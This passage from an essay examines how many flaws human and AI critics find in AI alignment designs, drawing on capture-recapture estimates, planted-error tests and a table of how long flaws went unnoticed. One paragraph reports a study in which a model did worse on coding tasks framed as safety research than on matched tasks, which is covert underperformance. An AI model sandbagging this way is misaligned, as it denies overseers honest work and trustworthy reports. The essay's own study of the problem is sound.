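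These averages do not show how much an extra reviewer would help. Suppose a paper has ten errors and each reviewer finds three. Five reviewers will together find about eight if each reviewer's three are a random selection, but only three if everyone finds the same ones. The BMJ's reviewers were probably somewhere between these two cases. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, so they must have found most of the other errors less often.

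Nobody seems to have run a trial like this on AI objectives, but it would not be hard. An organiser could show Harms's original formula for human power to researchers who had never seen it, give them four hours, and count how many described the ruinous policy. AI critics would need newly written designs, because their training data may include the forum post that explains the answer.

The result would depend heavily on which flaws the organiser planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, but the models caught his first set so easily that he found it useless. He made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. An organiser also cannot plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of, so a high score would show only that critics can find familiar kinds of flaws.

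### Counting flaws that two critics both find

Rediscovery gives an estimate without planting anything. Suppose Ana finds 12 flaws in a design, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's flaws, so he may have found about half of all the flaws there are. If his 10 are half the total, then

total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Ana and Ben found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

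The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. If Ana's and Ben's lists had shared 5 flaws instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, and if they had shared 7, it would be about 17. Someone also has to decide when two objections describe the same flaw, which ARC found difficult in its ELK contest.

The method assumes that Ben is as likely to find a flaw Ana missed as one she found. Critics with similar training usually break this assumption. Suppose the design has 40 flaws, but finding 20 of them requires a branch of mathematics that neither Ana nor Ben has studied. They search the other 20 independently and get the same lists as before. The formula still gives a total of 20, which implies that 4 flaws remain when there are actually 24, because it estimates only the flaws that people like Ana and Ben could find. Specialists who had studied SIKE for years could have underestimated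 its remaining flaws in the same way, because few of them knew the geometry that was eventually used to break it.

The estimate can also be too high. On a public forum, Ben will probably read Ana's comment and not repeat her points. If this reduces the overlap to 2, the formula gives a total of 60. In browser bounties, repairs also reduce the overlap. An organiser who wants a usable estimate should collect each critic's list privately before showing it to anyone else.

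AI critics are cheap enough to run in large numbers, but they make many of the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was worth only about two independent votes.

Litvak's results show the same problem. He tested eleven AI systems on 100 planted errors. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71, and together they caught 93, so all eleven missed the other 7. If the systems had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed the same one only about once in 6,500 errors. Several of the systems were versions of the same model, which partly explains the overlap.

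All seven errors that the systems missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. This suggests that such systems may also miss assumption gaps, because an unstated condition is also an omission. The paper on prover-estimator debate, for instance, did not clearly state that the two debaters needed similar abilities.

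Using both human and AI critics should help more than adding more AI critics. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) finds that human and AI reviewers mostly flag different paragraphs. But the two groups may be looking for different things, and a flagged paragraph may contain no error, so low overlap does not mean that many flaws remain.

### How long known flaws lasted

The table below gives the time between a design's publication and the public report of a flaw in it. The person who found the flaw may have known about it for some time before reporting it.

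| Design | Kind of flaw | Who found it | What prompted the discovery | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training an honest reporter on easy cases | Formula flaw | Christiano and colleagues, its authors | Playing builder and breaker | None: published together |
| Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward | Formula flaw | Byrnes | Taking the fitness example literally | Under 4 months |
| Attainable utility preservation | Formula flaw | A commenter, then Armstrong | Letting the agent build another agent | Under a year; about 2 years for the full argument |
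| Off-switch game | Assumption gap | Carey | Supposing a programming error | About 1 year |
| Prover-estimator debate | Wrong definition in a theorem | Chen, Li and Xun | Unknown | 401 days |
| Harms's formula for power | Formula flaw | Harms, its author | A forum user's toy problem | 528 days |
| Debate between AIs | Assumption and feasibility gaps | Barnes and Christiano, a co-inventor | Trials with people | 2 to 3 years |
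| Off-switch game | Assumption gap | Garber and colleagues | Giving each side private information | About 8 years |
| Hibbard's happiness reward | Formula flaw | Hibbard, its author | Others' work on the general problem | About 11 years |
| Utility indifference | Formula flaw | Soares and colleagues, including its inventor | Testing it against a list of requirements | Unclear |

In at least five of the ten rows, someone who helped create the design also helped find the flaw. This may be because authors know their designs best and return to them most often. It may also be because authors usually publish the flaws they find, while a reader who notices one may not.

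In most of the rows, someone found the flaw by doing something specific with the design, such as working through an example or running a trial. None of the rows records how long people spent looking, so a long interval may just mean that nobody had looked. The intervals in mathematics and cryptography vary even more, from six days for Deolalikar's draft to forty years for the false step in the classification of finite simple groups. A forum could collect better data by asking readers to record how long they spent on a design and which parts they checked, even if they found nothing.

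An average of these times would also be too short, because the table leaves out every flaw that nobody has found. Suppose ten designs published five years ago have one flaw each, and critics found four of the flaws after a year. The average time to detection would be one year, even though the other six flaws have gone unfound for five. Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they correct for it by including those patients in the calculation. Critics of AI designs cannot simply do the same, because a design with no known flaw may have no flaw.

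### AI systems as critics

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker from GPT-5. One copy of the model looked for mistakes and another tried to remove false alarms. The team limited the checker to mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and ran it on 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most of them minor.

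Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of these flags themselves, in 60 papers, and agreed with 263 of them, or 83%. To find out what the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of papers that they had co-written. It caught 60% of them. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the real number of mistakes per paper would be about

4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 = 6.4

This is only a rough figure. The 60 papers were not typical, since the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in each. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. The people who confirmed the flags had built the checker, so they may have judged its flags too leniently.

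In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used AI to look for errors in mathematics papers. He reports finding them in 11.4% of papers on dynamical systems, 3.6% of those on geometric topology, and seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. These rates deserve little weight because Rivin does not say how often the system's objections were correct, and in four of the seven Euler papers the system's own mathematics was wrong too. He also gives the number of papers as over 37,000 in one place and over 65,000 in another.

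*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also ran each system on clean copies to count its false alarms. Given a one-sentence request for a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught about 60% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%. The researchers' own system, which can run code and look up cited papers, caught 71%. On machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81%.

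Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, and objections to the mathematics were the main source of false alarms. But AI models did most of the judging, and a person checked their verdicts on only one paper. If the AI judges share the reviewers' blind spots, they could accept some bad objections.

Even so, the better systems caught about twice the share of planted errors that the medical reviewers did. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers, who read different papers with different errors and were not trying to list every mistake. Still, it suggests that a proposer should run an AI check before asking anyone to read a design.

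### Judging arguments that have no agreed answer

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls work "crisp" when everyone can check the answer, as when correcting a formula, and "fuzzy" when reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Alignment research contains a lot of fuzzy work, such as deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a powerful one.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can judge critiques in areas like this. It contains short arguments on philosophy, AI safety and related subjects, along with critiques of each. Experts gave every critique an overall score and rated it from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was and how successfully it attacked that target.

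One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The flaw is in the premise that all her beliefs are true, which has moral content if some of her beliefs are moral ones. The objection in one critique is that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because that premise only reports what she believes. Three experts scored the critique between 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

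Experts also disagree, but often because they read the text differently. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the critiques, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They settled most of their large disagreements, leaving three. Some raters came to agree on how strong a critique was while still disagreeing about whether its conclusion was true. These results are encouraging for judging critiques of AI designs, although the group was small and many of the raters worked together.

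Models have improved since then. By August 2026 the collection contained 1,461 critiques, and Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues combined it with tests of logical consistency and decision theory in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100 on the resulting index. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a perfect model would score about 91, because the human ratings are imprecise. According to Epoch AI, the critique part of the index measures how closely a model's ratings rise and fall with the experts' ratings, so the score is not the percentage of critiques a model judges correctly.

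A weaker judge may reward writing that merely sounds good. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested a smaller model on critiques that an expert had rated at 0.1 or below. The model gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the AI-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. After training on expert ratings, the model gave none of them a score that high. The AI-written critiques may have been unusually misleading, because AI judges had helped select them for the dataset. Even so, using an untrained judge like this one in a contest would risk rewarding fluent but poor critiques.

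Finding a new counterexample is a different skill from judging one. Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a language model propose counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts and another repair the definitions, like the breaker and builder in ARC's game. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid.

An organiser who tests an AI critic on psychology or astrophysics papers cannot assume that it will work as well on AI safety designs, even if it is capable of doing so. "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

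### When the critic is wrong

How often objections fail depends on who makes them and how. About one in six of the flags that Bianchi and colleagues checked were wrong, whereas at curl in 2025 more than 95% of reports did not describe a real vulnerability. In Cooper and colleagues' 2025 collection of conceptual arguments, the average critique scored a little over 0.3 out of 1. They chose critiques partly because they were hard for AI to judge, so this average is weak evidence about ordinary forum comments. No one seems to have counted how many objections to AI designs turn out to be mistaken.

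A mistaken objection can be quick to deal with. Wentworth, for example, answered a commenter's counterexample to his shutdown proposal in a single reply. But nobody settled whether Wentworth's suspicion about Holtman's proof was right, and an unresolved objection like this can put readers off a sound design.

Judging whether an objection is good takes time. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique when both texts were short. At ten minutes each, rating 100 critiques would take almost 17 hours, not counting the proposer's replies. A proposer who believes a bad objection may also abandon a good design or add a harmful patch. One of the AI reports to curl recommended a change that would have created a vulnerability.

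Some of this time is well spent, because a mistaken objection often reveals that the proposal is unclear. Armstrong rewrote his argument about second agents after finding that people had not understood it. If several competent readers misread a design in the same way, the people who build it might too.

A critic should therefore not have to be certain before speaking. If each objection has a 10% chance of being right and takes the proposer three hours to check, finding a real flaw takes about 30 hours. That is a small amount of time if developers might otherwise use the flawed design in a powerful AI, but a lot if the design is a rough sketch that its author will soon replace.

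Public criticism might also discourage people from proposing anything. The Alignment Journal's founders think it makes discussion more combative, but this is an opinion based on experience, and nobody seems to have measured how many proposals it prevents. Godlee's trial tested a related question by requiring some reviewers to sign their reports, but it measured how many errors they found, not how authors reacted.

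Counting posts would not show whether public criticism deters people from posting, because people who decide not to post leave no record. A contest organiser could learn more by randomly assigning entrants to receive critiques in public or in private, then comparing how many from each group enter again. This would still miss people who didn't enter the contest because they feared public criticism.
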